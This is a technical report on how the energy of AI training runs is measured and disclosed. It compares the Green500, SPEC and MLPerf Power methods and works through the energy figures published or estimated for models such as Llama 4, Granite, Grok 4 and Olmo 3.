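# Measuring and reporting the energy of frontier AI training: what the Green500 and SPEC power protocols offer

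## Background: power, energy and the benchmarks that measure them

Training a frontier AI model, one near the limit of what current systems can do, keeps thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Some developers publish a figure for the electricity this takes. They are not bound by common rules, so each chooses which chips, hours and parts of the building to count.

Since 2007 the Green500 list has ranked supercomputers by how much computation they perform for each watt of power. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, has a similar method for ordinary servers. The rules for both specify what a machine must run during the measurement, how long the measurement lasts and which equipment counts. Whether AI developers could adopt similar rules, and whether outsiders could then check and compare their figures, depends a good deal on the details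 of these measurements.

### Power, energy and average power

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power summed over time. One watt is one joule of energy per second, so a kilowatt-hour, the unit on a household electricity bill, is 3.6 million joules.

A server that draws 10 kilowatts for six hours of work and then 4 kilowatts for two idle hours uses 60 + 8 = 68 kilowatt-hours, and its average power is 68 ÷ 8 = 8.5 kilowatts. Measuring only the first six hours would give an average of 10 kilowatts, which is correct for those hours. An average power figure therefore means little without the period it covers, and calculating energy from it requires knowing how long the job ran.

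A meter can measure average power in two ways. It can sample the power at short intervals and average the samples, or it can keep a running total of energy, as a household meter does. With a running total, the average power is the difference between the first and last readings divided by the time between them. TOP500's *Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Power Measurement Methodology*, the rulebook behind the Green500, allows both methods. It includes a trace from a real supercomputer in which one-second samples fluctuate, very probably because the sampling drifts in and out of phase with the alternating current. A meter that adds up energy many times within each cycle of the current largely avoids this problem.

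In the example, the server spends its last two hours in active idle, which means it is ready for work but has none. This state is different from sleep or hibernation. The methodology treats a machine's active idle power as constant, so an operator can measure it on any convenient day.

### From the grid to the chip

A utility delivers electricity to a large data centre at tens or hundreds of thousands of volts. Transformers on the site lower the voltage in stages to a few hundred volts. The current then usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries bridge brief outages. Cables or metal bars carry it to the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. A power supply in the rack converts the alternating current to direct current at a much lower voltage. Regulators on the circuit board then lower the voltage again, to around one volt, for the accelerator, a chip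 such as a GPU or one of Google's TPUs that does most of the arithmetic in AI training.

Each of these conversions loses some electricity as heat, so the power attributed to a chip depends on where the meter sits. Suppose an accelerator draws 700 watts, and the regulators pass on 90% of the power they receive, the power supply 95%, and the transformers and batteries together 97%. The site must then take in 700 ÷ (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97), or about 844 watts, to feed that chip. Two developers could honestly report figures a fifth apart for the same chip doing the same work. The gap widens if the meter also covers the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans, and the network switches and storage that many servers share. TOP500 gives the output of the building transformer and the entrance to each rack as typical places to put a meter, and meters in those two places cover quite different equipment.

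Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. To remove that heat, fans blow air across the components, or pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. Other pumps and fans then carry the heat to chillers, cooling towers or radiators outside. Fans inside a server run on the server's power supply, while the building's pumps and chillers are on separate circuits. A meter at the rack therefore measures the energy used by the server fans but not by the building's cooling equipment, and rules on cooling have to account for this difference.

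Data-centre operators summarise the overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy delivered to its computing equipment

A site that uses 12 gigawatt-hours in a year and delivers 10 of them to its computers has a PUE of 1.2. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0. Anyone who has metered only the computers can multiply their energy use by the PUE to estimate the whole site's. But PUE doesn't measure how well the computers use their energy, and it can rise even when the site uses no more energy in total. For example, if servers use 100 kilowatt-hours, including 5 for internal fans, and the rest of the building uses 20, the PUE is 120 ÷ 100 = 1.2. If the operator then replaces the fans with building pumps that also use 5 kilowatt-hours, the total is still 120, but the servers account for only 95 of it, so the PUE rises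 to 1.26.

### What the machines do in training and inference

A training run begins with pre-training. Developers feed the model a very large body of text, often with images and other data, cut into small pieces called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the software divides a batch of data among the accelerators, which compute the model's predictions and measure the error. They then work backwards through the model to find how a small change in each parameter would change the error. They exchange and combine these results over the network, and every copy of the model receives the same update before the next step begins. Engineers call this synchronous training because no chip can run ahead of the others. Thousands of accelerators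 do heavy arithmetic at the same time, then slow down together while they exchange results, so the power draw of the whole installation can swing with every step.

A pre-training run repeats the step many thousands of times, and over weeks some hardware will fail. If a single accelerator fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 20,000 will have a failure about every two hours and ten minutes. The software therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and whatever else it needs to resume. After a failure, engineers or automatic tools replace the faulty part and restart from the last checkpoint, and the cluster repeats the steps it had taken since. With a checkpoint every twenty minutes, this cluster would lose ten minutes of work per failure on average, close to 8% of its time, not counting the restart. The metered energy includes the electricity used for the lost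 steps.

After pre-training comes post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, where they score answers the model generates and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating the answers, so the machines behave less like a cluster in pre-training and more like one that serves customers.

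Operators serve customers through inference, the use of a trained model to respond to requests. The accelerators first process the user's prompt, many tokens at a time, and then generate the reply one token at a time. Operators group requests from many users so the chips process them together. Inference continues for as long as the operator offers the model, whereas a training run has a final step. The load rises and falls with demand, and servers kept ready for peaks spend part of the day in active idle.

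### The Green500 and its measurement rules

The TOP500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, using a benchmark called Linpack, or HPL in its current form. HPL solves one very large system of linear equations. For *n* equations in *n* unknowns, this takes about ⅔*n*³ arithmetic operations, and dividing that number by the time taken gives a speed in operations per second, or flop/s. Wu-chun Feng and Kirk Cameron of Virginia Tech started the Green500 in 2007 in response to a ranking that rewarded speed however much electricity it used. The Green500 ranks the TOP500 machines by energy efficiency instead of speed (TOP500, 2024).

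The Green500 divides a machine's HPL speed by its average power and reports the result in gigaflops per watt. Since a watt is a joule per second, the seconds cancel, and a gigaflop per watt is a billion operations per joule.

That division is only as good as the power figure. The Energy Efficient High Performance Computing Working Group developed the measurement methodology together with the Green500, the TOP500 and the Green Grid, the industry consortium that popularised PUE. They wrote it for people who design and buy supercomputers and need to compare systems and vendors. They also meant it to apply to a variety of workloads, with HPL as the first, which is one reason to look at it with AI in mind. TOP500 divides a power measurement into four aspects:

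- time: how often the meter takes a reading, over what part of the run, and which results the operator must submit;
- fraction of the machine: how much of it the operator actually meters, when the rest is an extrapolation;
- subsystems: whether the figure covers the network, storage and internal cooling as well as the computing nodes;
- point of measurement: where along the path of the electricity the meter sits, and how accurate it is.

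Each aspect has three increasingly strict levels, called adequate (Level 1), moderate (Level 2) and best (Level 3). A measurement's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any aspect, so one that reaches Level 3 on three aspects and Level 1 on the fourth is Level 1 overall.

SPEC addresses the same problem for the server market. Its members include computer manufacturers, software companies and universities, and it publishes benchmarks and the rules for running them. Its best-known power benchmark, SPECpower_ssj2008, runs a simulated business workload on a server at a series of loads, from full load down to active idle, and relates the work done to the power drawn. SPEC also has a general methodology for measuring power in server benchmarks, and MLPerf, a family of machine-learning benchmarks, has drawn on SPEC's tools. The supercomputing rules also refer operators to SPEC's list of accepted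 power meters.

### The current standings

In June 2026 KAIROS, a small machine at the University of Toulouse, led the Green500 at 73.28 gigaflops per watt, or about 14 trillionths of a joule per operation. The table below lists the top five machines (TOP500, 2026). The last column, which is not in the published table, is the listed speed divided by the listed power.

| Rank | System | HPL speed (petaflop/s) | Power (kW) | Listed efficiency (gigaflops/W) | Speed ÷ power (gigaflops/W) |
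|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | KAIROS, France | 3.05 | 46 | 73.28 | 66 |
| 2 | ROMEO-2025, France | 9.86 | 160 | 70.91 | 62 |
| 3 | Levante GPU extension, Germany | 6.75 | 110 | 69.43 | 61 |
| 4 | Isambard-AI phase 1, United Kingdom | 7.42 | 117 | 68.84 | 63 |
| 5 | Otus (GPU only), Germany | 4.66 | not listed | 68.18 | – |

The last two columns should agree but don't, most likely because sites can submit a second HPL run tuned for efficiency. The Green500 would then rank the machine on that run, while the speed and power in the table come from the run tuned for speed. The 46 kilowatts listed for KAIROS is therefore probably not the power used to calculate its efficiency figure of 73.28. A reader cannot reconstruct the winning figure from the table alone, even though the Green500 publishes its rules.

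The first three machines share one architecture and had already taken the top three places in the previous November's edition (TOP500, 2025). Efficiency tends to fall slightly as a system of a given design grows, which favors KAIROS, the smallest of the three. ROMEO-2025 is about three times as fast as KAIROS and scores about 3% lower.

The next Green500 came out on 16 November 2026, the date of *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), a press release from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body. TOP500 (2026) reports that the ten fastest machines on that day's TOP500 were unchanged and that only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history. That leaves few candidates to displace June's leaders in efficiency, but even one small system could do so, since KAIROS, one of those leaders, ranked only 446th by speed in June.

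LineShine in Shenzhen is at the other end of the scale, as the fastest machine on both TOP500 lists of 2026. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) list it at 2,198 petaflop/s and 42,220 kilowatts, or 52 gigaflops per watt. It is about 720 times as fast as KAIROS and draws more than 900 times the power. They also list the size of the problem LineShine solved, about 37.6 million equations, which lets us estimate the energy of the run. The HPL formula gives 3.6 × 10²² operations, which take about four and a half hours at LineShine's speed. At 42.2 megawatts, the run would use roughly 190 megawatt-hours.

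## Rating a machine and accounting for a training run

LineShine's 52 gigaflops per watt is an efficiency rating, which describes the machine by the work it does per unit of energy on a fixed workload. The roughly 190 megawatt-hours used by its HPL run is an energy account, the total for one job. The term "AI training energy" can refer to either kind of figure.

If a machine's rating looks odd, its operator can run the HPL benchmark again, and a rival with similar hardware can try it too. Nobody will repeat a frontier training run to check its energy use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 cost $490 million, and a second run would have different hardware failures and restarts anyway. An account of a training run therefore depends on the meter readings the developer kept from that run, because they can't be recovered later.

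A developer whose cluster has the better efficiency rating can still use more energy to train a model. Suppose developer A's cluster performs 0.5 trillion training operations per joule and developer B's performs 0.4 trillion. A trains a model with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and B trains a smaller one with 7.2 × 10²⁴. Dividing operations by efficiency gives 7.2 × 10¹³ joules for A, or 20,000 megawatt-hours, and 1.8 × 10¹³ joules for B, or 5,000 megawatt-hours. A's rating is 25% better, but its training run used four times as much energy. The same run on B's cluster would have used 25,000 megawatt-hours, so A's better rating saved 5,000 megawatt-hours, the same amount B used in total.

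SPEC's *Power and Performance Benchmark Methodology* (2025) requires benchmark owners to tell customers that performance-per-watt results "do not represent the exact power consumption" they will see in their own data centres. Benchmarks run a machine steadily at the highest load it can manage, which is not how most computers are used. SPEC names supercomputing as an exception, and pre-training is similar because the developer wants every chip busy all the time. A full-load rating would probably mislead less for pre-training than for an office server.

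Supercomputer rankings also reveal little about total energy use. In *Modeling the Carbon Footprint of HPC*, Rao and Chien (2025) set out to estimate the emissions of every machine on the November 2024 TOP500 list. After seventeen years of Green500 ratings, the TOP500 list gave annual electricity use for none of the 500 systems, and other public sources gave it for only eight.

### Ratings, metered accounts or estimates

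AI developers could publish ratings on a common benchmark or metered accounts of their real runs. Or everyone could settle for estimates calculated from chip-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) or from the number of operations.

Ratings are the easiest of these to check. Every machine does the same work, so a difference in the result comes from the machine and its software, and an inspector could watch the whole test. A rating reveals nothing about the size or length of a secret training run, so it should be the option secretive companies accept most readily. It also rewards engineers for cutting waste.

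A rating doesn't account for how much computing is done. If efficiency doubles and developers respond by running three times as many operations, energy use rises by half. Economists call this a rebound effect, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, uses it to argue that efficiency gains alone won't reliably reduce the total. A good score on one task also may not carry over to another, because power, as SPEC notes, depends heavily on both workload and configuration.

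Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that reports should give the quantity people need to know. Researchers often count operations as a stand-in for the resources a run uses, but the count can track energy poorly. A grid planner needs megawatt-hours, which a metered account provides, including the energy used during waiting time and repeated steps.

*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024) recommends measuring at the "cumulative server level", which means adding up the energy of whole servers. Developers who rent their machines don't own the meters, but German law already requires data-centre operators to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) answers the usual objection that this is too much work by accounting for energy use stage by stage for the Olmo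 3 family of models.

Metering doesn't make accounts comparable, though. Fernandez and colleagues borrow from life cycle assessment, the established method for adding up a product's impact from raw material to disposal. An assessor first defines a functional unit (the thing delivered) and a boundary (which processes count). Two totals are comparable only if they share both. Developers A and B above each delivered "one trained model", but A's was larger and presumably more capable, so A's use of 20,000 megawatt-hours against B's 5,000 doesn't show that A was wasteful. Outsiders also have to trust the reported figures, since only the developer or its landlord can read the meter.

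An estimate avoids that dependence, because anyone who knows the type of chip and the hours can make one without the developer's help. The open-source *Position* paper defends rough figures because they are meant to show trends and relative sizes, and because small teams can't be expected to run an audit. It answers the objection that developers will understate their use by arguing that hardware and hours give outsiders a baseline, against which a gross understatement would stand out. This works only if the developer reports the hours accurately.

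When Rao and Chien added better public data to their rough estimates, the carbon figure for a single machine changed by as much as 77.5%, but the total for all 500 machines changed by only 2.85% because the individual corrections largely cancelled out. This makes rough estimates more reassuring for forecasting a whole sector, but it doesn't help someone comparing two machines.

A buyer choosing between two clusters wants a rating, while a regulator asking how much electricity a model took wants an account. No rating can replace an account, however good the benchmark, because a rating doesn't include the size of the training run. Estimates can substitute for an account when the developer publishes nothing, and can also be used to check an account that looks too small.

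### One run, four totals

Even an account of a single training run can give several energy totals. A hypothetical run uses 2,000 servers with 8 accelerators each for 60 days. That is 16,000 accelerators for 1,440 hours, or 23.04 million accelerator-hours. The manufacturer rates each accelerator at 0.7 kilowatts. Meters on the servers show an average of 8.5 kilowatts each, the network and storage draw another 1.5 megawatts, and the site's PUE is 1.15.

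| What the developer counts | Calculation | Average power (MW) | Energy (MWh) | kWh per accelerator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at rated power | 16,000 × 0.7 kW × 1,440 h | 11.2 | 16,128 | 0.70 |
| Metered servers | 2,000 × 8.5 kW × 1,440 h | 17.0 | 24,480 | 1.06 |
| Servers, network and storage | (17.0 + 1.5) MW × 1,440 h | 18.5 | 26,640 | 1.16 |
| Whole site | 26,640 MWh × 1.15 | 21.3 | 30,636 | 1.33 |

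The largest total is 1.9 times the smallest, so if two developers publish only their totals and one is 50% higher, a reader can't tell which developer used more electricity.

More than half of the gap is between the first two rows, because the first row contains two errors that only partly offset each other. Rated power is an upper limit, and SPEC calls such limits "usually quite liberal". If the accelerators averaged 0.6 kilowatts each, they used 13,824 megawatt-hours, less than the first row shows. The other 3.7 kilowatts in each server then went to ordinary processors, memory, fans and conversion losses, which the first row omits. Because of this omission, a calculation from rated power greatly understates the energy of the run, even though it overstates the energy of the chips.

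The invented run's proportions are realistic, though its building overhead is a little low. Epoch AI calculated the same steps in an analysis of power use in AI data centres, using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. Servers draw 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, all computing equipment draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the site draws 1.4 times the power of the equipment. The site therefore draws 2.44 times the power of the GPUs, compared with 1.9 times in the invented run. Most of the difference comes from the factor of 1.4, which is a PUE for a site at peak load. With Epoch AI's ratios, the whole-site figure for the invented run would be about 39,400 megawatt-hours.

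The last column gives energy per accelerator-hour, which doesn't depend on the size of the run, so it can be used to compare the invented run with developers' published figures. Most of these are for the Nvidia H100, which also has a rated power of 0.7 kilowatts.

### What developers have published

Most of the leading developers have published no energy figures to compare. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In an article on the results, Stanford (2025) listed ten companies that had disclosed no information on energy, carbon or water as of December 2025: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

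IBM and the business-software company Writer each earned the index's point for training energy. Meta did not, although it publishes enough information to calculate it. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit laboratory which built Olmo 3, gives the most detailed account. The only figure for Grok 4 is an outside estimate by Epoch AI.

| Model | GPU-hours (millions) | Energy (MWh) | kWh per GPU-hour | How the figure arises |
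|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palmyra X5 (Writer) | 0.34 | 140 | 0.40 | assumed power per chip |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (Meta) | 7.38 | 5,166 | 0.70 | rated chip power |
| Granite 3.0 8B (IBM) | 0.83 | 757 | 0.91 | rated chip power × PUE |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 246 | 310,000 | 1.26 | three-quarters of rated power × assumed overheads |
| Olmo 3 32B, pre-training only (AI2) | 1.05 | 1,423 | 1.36 | metered chip power × overheads |

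Meta gives no energy total for Llama 4, so the 5,166 megawatt-hours is Meta's GPU-hours multiplied by 700 watts. The model card, the fact sheet that comes with the model, appears on Microsoft Azure's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page and lists 5.0 million GPU-hours for Scout, 2.38 million for Maverick, a power of 700 watts and emissions of 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, the index's scorers withheld the energy point because a figure in watts isn't an amount of energy. That is correct but a bit harsh, since anyone can calculate the energy from the GPU-hours and the power.

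More seriously, it is unclear what the 700 watts covers. Meta describes it as the peak capacity of each GPU "adjusted for power usage efficiency", but 700 watts is the H100's rated power with no visible adjustment. Dividing the emissions figure of 1,999 tonnes by 5,166 megawatt-hours gives 0.387 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, almost the same as the US grid average of 0.39 that IBM and Writer used. Meta very probably multiplied hours by rated power by something close to that average, and added nothing for the rest of the server or the building. If so, Llama 4 belongs in the first row of the invented run, and in the same proportions its whole-site figure would be about 9,800 megawatt-hours.

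Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* reproduces IBM's calculation: 832,102 GPU-hours × 700 watts × a PUE of 1.3. This applies the PUE to the chips alone and leaves out the rest of the server and the network, so the total matches no real set of machines. For the invented run, the same method gives 18,547 megawatt-hours, well below what the servers alone used.

IBM also says the model trained for 120 days on 768 H100s, which would be 2.2 million GPU-hours if the chips ran the whole time. But it reports 832,102 GPU-hours, which those chips would complete in about 45 days. The cluster may have done other work in between, or stood idle. If it stood idle, IBM's formula counts no energy for that time.

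Writer's 140 megawatt-hours is the lowest figure relative to chip-hours, and the hardest to believe. According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, the company assumed 0.4 kilowatts per chip "including datacenter overhead". But the server version of the A100, the H100's predecessor, is rated at 0.4 kilowatts by itself, which leaves nothing for overhead. Writer also describes the hardware as a mixture of A100s and H100s in one answer and as 512 H100s in another. If all the chips were H100s, they alone would have used 238 megawatt-hours at rated power.

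The amount of computation provides another check on Writer's figures. The company reports 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 340,000 GPU-hours, or about 980 trillion per second for each chip. That is nearly the H100's theoretical maximum in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, while IBM's chips averaged 189 trillion. Unless Writer relied heavily on faster 8-bit arithmetic, either its operation count is too high or its GPU-hours are too low. If the GPU-hours are too low, so is the energy figure.

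Operation counts are an unreliable basis for the energy figure. The index's sample answer for developers converts operations to energy at 3.74 × 10²¹ per megawatt-hour. This matches an A100 running constantly at peak speed on 300 watts, with no power counted for the rest of the server. Stanford CRFM records 5.66 × 10²³ operations for Granite, so the sample conversion would give 151 megawatt-hours, a fifth of what IBM reported from chip-hours. Chips in a real run spend a good deal of their time waiting for data or for one another, and they draw power while they wait.

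Morrison and colleagues at AI2 recorded the power of each GPU at intervals of less than a second, then multiplied by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by a PUE of 1.2 supplied by the data-centre operator. This gives 1,423 megawatt-hours for pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model. That total implies that the GPUs averaged about 650 watts, or 93% of their rated power, so rated power would have been a decent estimate for the chips in pre-training. Meta's figure is low mostly because it leaves out other equipment.

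The 1.74 factor is less reliable than the chip readings because it comes from Epoch AI's ratios for GB200 systems (1.53 × 1.14), while Olmo 3 trained on older H100 servers. Epoch AI used 2.03 for H100s in its Grok 4 estimate, which would raise the 1,423 megawatt-hours to 1,660. A meter on the servers would have removed most of this uncertainty. Of the four rows in the invented run, AI2 measured the chips and estimated the other three.

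Its readings also show when chip-hours are a poor guide to energy. In reinforcement learning, some of Olmo 3's GPUs generated answers and drew about 600 watts each. Others updated the model and drew only 130 to 220 watts each, because they spent about three-quarters of the time waiting for those answers. Across the final runs, Morrison and colleagues' figures work out at 1.35 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour for the shared 32-billion-parameter base model and 0.79 for the post-training of its Instruct version. Applying the base model's rate to that post-training would overstate its energy by 70%. The fixed 1.74 probably understates it, since a server's fans and processors don't slow down in proportion when a GPU waits.

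All the final runs for Olmo 3 together took 1,947 megawatt-hours, and the whole project, with its experiments and failed runs, took about 12,300.

Some developers publish carbon instead of energy, and it is hard to convert one to the other. For Llama 3.1, Meta reported 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid, and zero for the same electricity by the market-based method, which credits the company for the renewable electricity it buys. A Hugging Face user, mrchrisadams, asked Meta how it calculated these figures in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint of training*. The model card gives 39.3 million GPU-hours, which at 700 watts is 27,510 megawatt-hours, so the implied carbon factor is 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. For Llama 4 it was 0.39. The difference could come from a dirtier grid or from a small allowance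 for overhead, and we can't tell which from the tonnage.

Mistral's 2025 study of its model Mistral Large 2 had much more outside scrutiny. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's ecological transition agency, ADEME, and two more consultancies reviewed the result. The study reported 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water, according to figures quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Both figures cover training plus 18 months of use, so neither gives the energy of the training run. At the US grid average, 20,400 tonnes would correspond to about 52,000 megawatt-hours. On a mostly nuclear grid like France's, it could correspond to several times as much energy, less whatever share of the carbon comes from manufacturing the hardware. Stanford still counted Mistral among the ten silent companies, most likely because its index scores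 each company on its current flagship model.

Grok 4 is the only model in the table trained at the very largest scale, and xAI didn't supply its energy figure. Epoch AI estimated it by multiplying 246 million H100-hours by 700 watts, by 2.03 for other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2 and by three-quarters, since clusters in training typically draw about that share of their peak power. The result is roughly 310,000 megawatt-hours, more than 200 times the energy used to pre-train Olmo 3 32B. The gap is so wide that the choice of multipliers hardly affects the comparison. If Grok 4's chips ran as close to peak power as AI2's did, the estimate would rise by about a quarter.

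The chip-hours are much less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from what was known about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If the true number is half the estimated 246 million, the energy is also half the estimate. xAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the number, even without metering its servers.

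## Fixing the workload

Developers train different models, so even perfect metering would not show whose machines were more efficient. Comparing them requires a benchmark, which according to SPEC needs a workload, a way to run it consistently from a similar starting state, a definition of the result, and rules for fair comparison. For AI training, the workload is the hardest of these to settle.

### What Linpack fixes and what it leaves open

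The TOP500's rules have long required HPL runs to solve their equations in 64-bit arithmetic. The rules also exclude shortcuts that need fewer than the standard ⅔*n*³ operations, such as Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. At the end of the run the program puts its solution back into the equations, and the run counts only if the error is tiny.

The submitter chooses the rest, including the number of equations, how the software divides them among the processors, and the chips' clock speeds. Most sites choose as many equations as fit in memory. Storing *n* equations takes 8*n*² bytes, so LineShine's 37.6 million equations fill about 11 petabytes. Doubling *n* takes four times the memory but eight times the arithmetic, so the chips do more calculation for each number they fetch and spend less time waiting.

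Two sites with different values of *n* do different amounts of work, but the formula gives the exact amount, and dividing it by the energy used makes their results comparable. Training has no equivalent formula. Sites can count the operations, but doubling them doesn't make a model twice as good, and some ways of running them faster make the model learn more slowly.

### SPEC's warnings and the L-CSC cluster

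SPEC warns benchmark designers that one workload can represent only one kind of use. A test that mostly exercises the processor is informative about the processor but provides little information about disks or networks, so SPEC advises buyers to look at several workloads. It also wants designers to forbid optimisations that save power only on the benchmark, and to encourage techniques that other users could adopt.

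The L-CSC cluster shows how hard it can be to draw that line. GSI, a heavy-ion research centre in Darmstadt, built it to simulate the force that binds quarks together. It topped the Green500 in November 2014 at 5.27 gigaflops per watt. *The L-CSC cluster* (Rohr, Nešković and Lindenstruth, 2018) describes the tuning.

The cluster's GPUs had a standard clock speed of 900 MHz. Under Linpack, many of them hit their power limit at that speed and kept dropping to a slower clock and back, which wasted energy. The team searched combinations of voltage, clock speed, fan speed and Linpack settings and settled on 774 MHz, at the lowest voltage that kept every GPU stable. They also ran a version of their Linpack code that gives up a little speed to save power, and started the servers over the network so they could switch off the disks and the Ethernet ports.

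The lower clock speed satisfies SPEC's rule. GSI's main physics code is limited by memory speed, and its core routine lost less than 1.5% of its performance at the efficient settings, so the cluster could run that way every day. The power-saving version of Linpack is harder to defend, since it benefits only people running Linpack. Switching off the disks conflicts with another SPEC rule, which requires testers to measure a server as a customer would install it, with non-essential equipment left on. The power saved was probably small, because each server's disk used little power compared with its four 275-watt GPUs.

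L-CSC also supports the warning about single workloads. Linpack ran at about 1,350 gigaflops per GPU, while the core routine of the physics code ran at 135, so nobody could have used the cluster's Green500 score to work out how much energy a physics result took.

Rohr and colleagues also found large differences between GPUs of the same model. In a matrix-multiplication test at 900 MHz, the best averaged 1,250 gigaflops and the worst between 950 and 1,100. The slower GPUs needed a higher voltage and hit the power limit sooner. SPEC asks benchmark owners to forbid "sorting", or picking the best components for the test. An AI developer with 100,000 accelerators could easily pick out a few hundred good ones, so a protocol for AI would need the same rule.

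### Training to a quality target

MLCommons, the industry consortium that runs MLPerf, addresses the missing formula by specifying a model, a dataset and a quality target for each MLPerf Training test. The result is the time a system takes to reach the target. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* gives the target for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, as a log perplexity of 5.6 on C4, a public collection of web text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

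MLPerf could have fixed the number of training steps instead. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced the suite, explains that rewarding throughput alone is a problem because an optimisation that increases throughput can also increase the time to a solution. For example, larger batches let a cluster process more tokens per second, but the model may then need more tokens to reach the same quality.

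The amount of training needed to reach a quality target varies between runs, because training starts from random numbers and takes the data in random order. MLCommons therefore requires several runs of each test, drops the fastest and the slowest, and averages the others. If a run reaches the target in fewer passes through the data than the reference version needed with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the result to the expected number of passes. The average times still vary by roughly 2.5% in either direction for image tests and 5% for the others. If energy varies as much as time does, a difference of 3% between two language-model results means very little.

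Submitters can enter a closed or an open division. The closed division requires the same model as the reference version and is meant for comparing hardware and software. The open division allows a different model or training method.

### How MLPerf Power measures training

*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the suite adds energy measurement to these tests. When a test runs on a single server, as in MLPerf's inference tests, a separate computer starts the work and records readings from a SPEC-approved power analyser. The tester uses a trial run to find the peak current and voltage, then fixes the analyser's range to suit them.

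Attaching a power analyser to every server in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs is impractical, so MLPerf relies on operators' existing sensors to measure training. Operators read each server's power through a built-in management interface, preferably one that works independently of the training job. An operator who can't measure individual servers may read the unit that distributes power to a group of them, provided every server in the group is working on the job.

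MLPerf's software finds the start and stop marks in the performance log and adds up the energy used by all the servers and network switches between those marks. This total, called the "energy to train", excludes preparation before the start mark and the data centre's overhead.

Switches are the main equipment whose power submitters may estimate, as long as they document the method. Switches often have poorer sensors than servers, and cloud companies don't like to show competitors their network layouts. On a small cluster, estimating the switches has little effect on accuracy. Suppose 64 servers average 10 kilowatts each for half an hour, and the operator estimates the switches at 20 kilowatts in total. The cluster uses 320 + 10 = 330 kilowatt-hours, and a 50% error in the estimate changes that by only 1.5%. L-CSC's three switches drew an even smaller share of the power, 257 watts out of 57.2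 kilowatts. In the GB200 systems that Epoch AI analysed, however, equipment outside the servers adds 14% to the servers' power, so a poor estimate would matter more.

A committee of specialists checks that each submission is complete, that the sensors meet the accuracy requirements, and that the power is plausible for the hardware and the task. Submitters must document the accuracy and calibration of their sensors. MLCommons publishes the configurations and logs, and keeps a record of results it later changes or withdraws. The reviewers depend on the submitter's own readings, but most of the figures developers give for real training runs have had far less scrutiny.

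Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 measurements from 60 systems. Only 12 of the measurements are of training, and the other 1,829 are of inference, on anything from microcontrollers to data-centre servers. The largest training submission with power data drew about 500 kilowatts. Tschand and colleagues estimate that the largest without power data drew around 10 megawatts.

The training results include one task, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, at three cluster sizes. With more accelerators, the task finished sooner but used more energy. The chips spent more of their time exchanging results, and the additional switches drew power.

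Two findings from inference also matter when designing a training workload. When data-centre systems running the language model BERT had to keep 99.9% of its original accuracy instead of 99%, they did about half as much work per joule on average, so a small change in the quality target can have a large effect on energy. On identical hardware, efficiency improved between consecutive rounds in 89% of cases, and by more than half in 18%, presumably because of better software. A rating therefore applies to a machine with a particular version of its software.

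### Power results since 2024

MLPerf Training had no power results until version 4.0. Kanter (2024), writing as head of MLPerf, announced the first ones in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training on new benchmarks, results and power measurement*. They came from Sustainable Metal Cloud, which cools its servers by immersing them in liquid. Firmus, the company behind the service, says in *Global leadership* that it measured power at the shelves that feed the servers in each rack.

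| Round | Date | Power results from | Largest pre-training test |
|---|---|---|---|
| v4.0 | June 2024 | Sustainable Metal Cloud | GPT-3 175B |
| v4.1 | November 2024 | Dell | GPT-3 175B |
| v5.0 | June 2025 | Lenovo | Llama 3.1 405B |
| v5.1 | November 2025 | none announced | Llama 3.1 405B |
| v6.0 | June 2026 | none announced | DeepSeek-V3 671B |

MLCommons welcomed Dell's power results when it announced version 4.1 and Lenovo's when it announced version 5.0 (MLCommons, 2025). The version 5.1 announcement, reproduced in insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), mentions no power results. Neither does the announcement for version 6.0, a round with 24 participating organisations (MLCommons, 2026). Since MLCommons had drawn attention to power in each of the three earlier rounds, the last two very probably had no power results.

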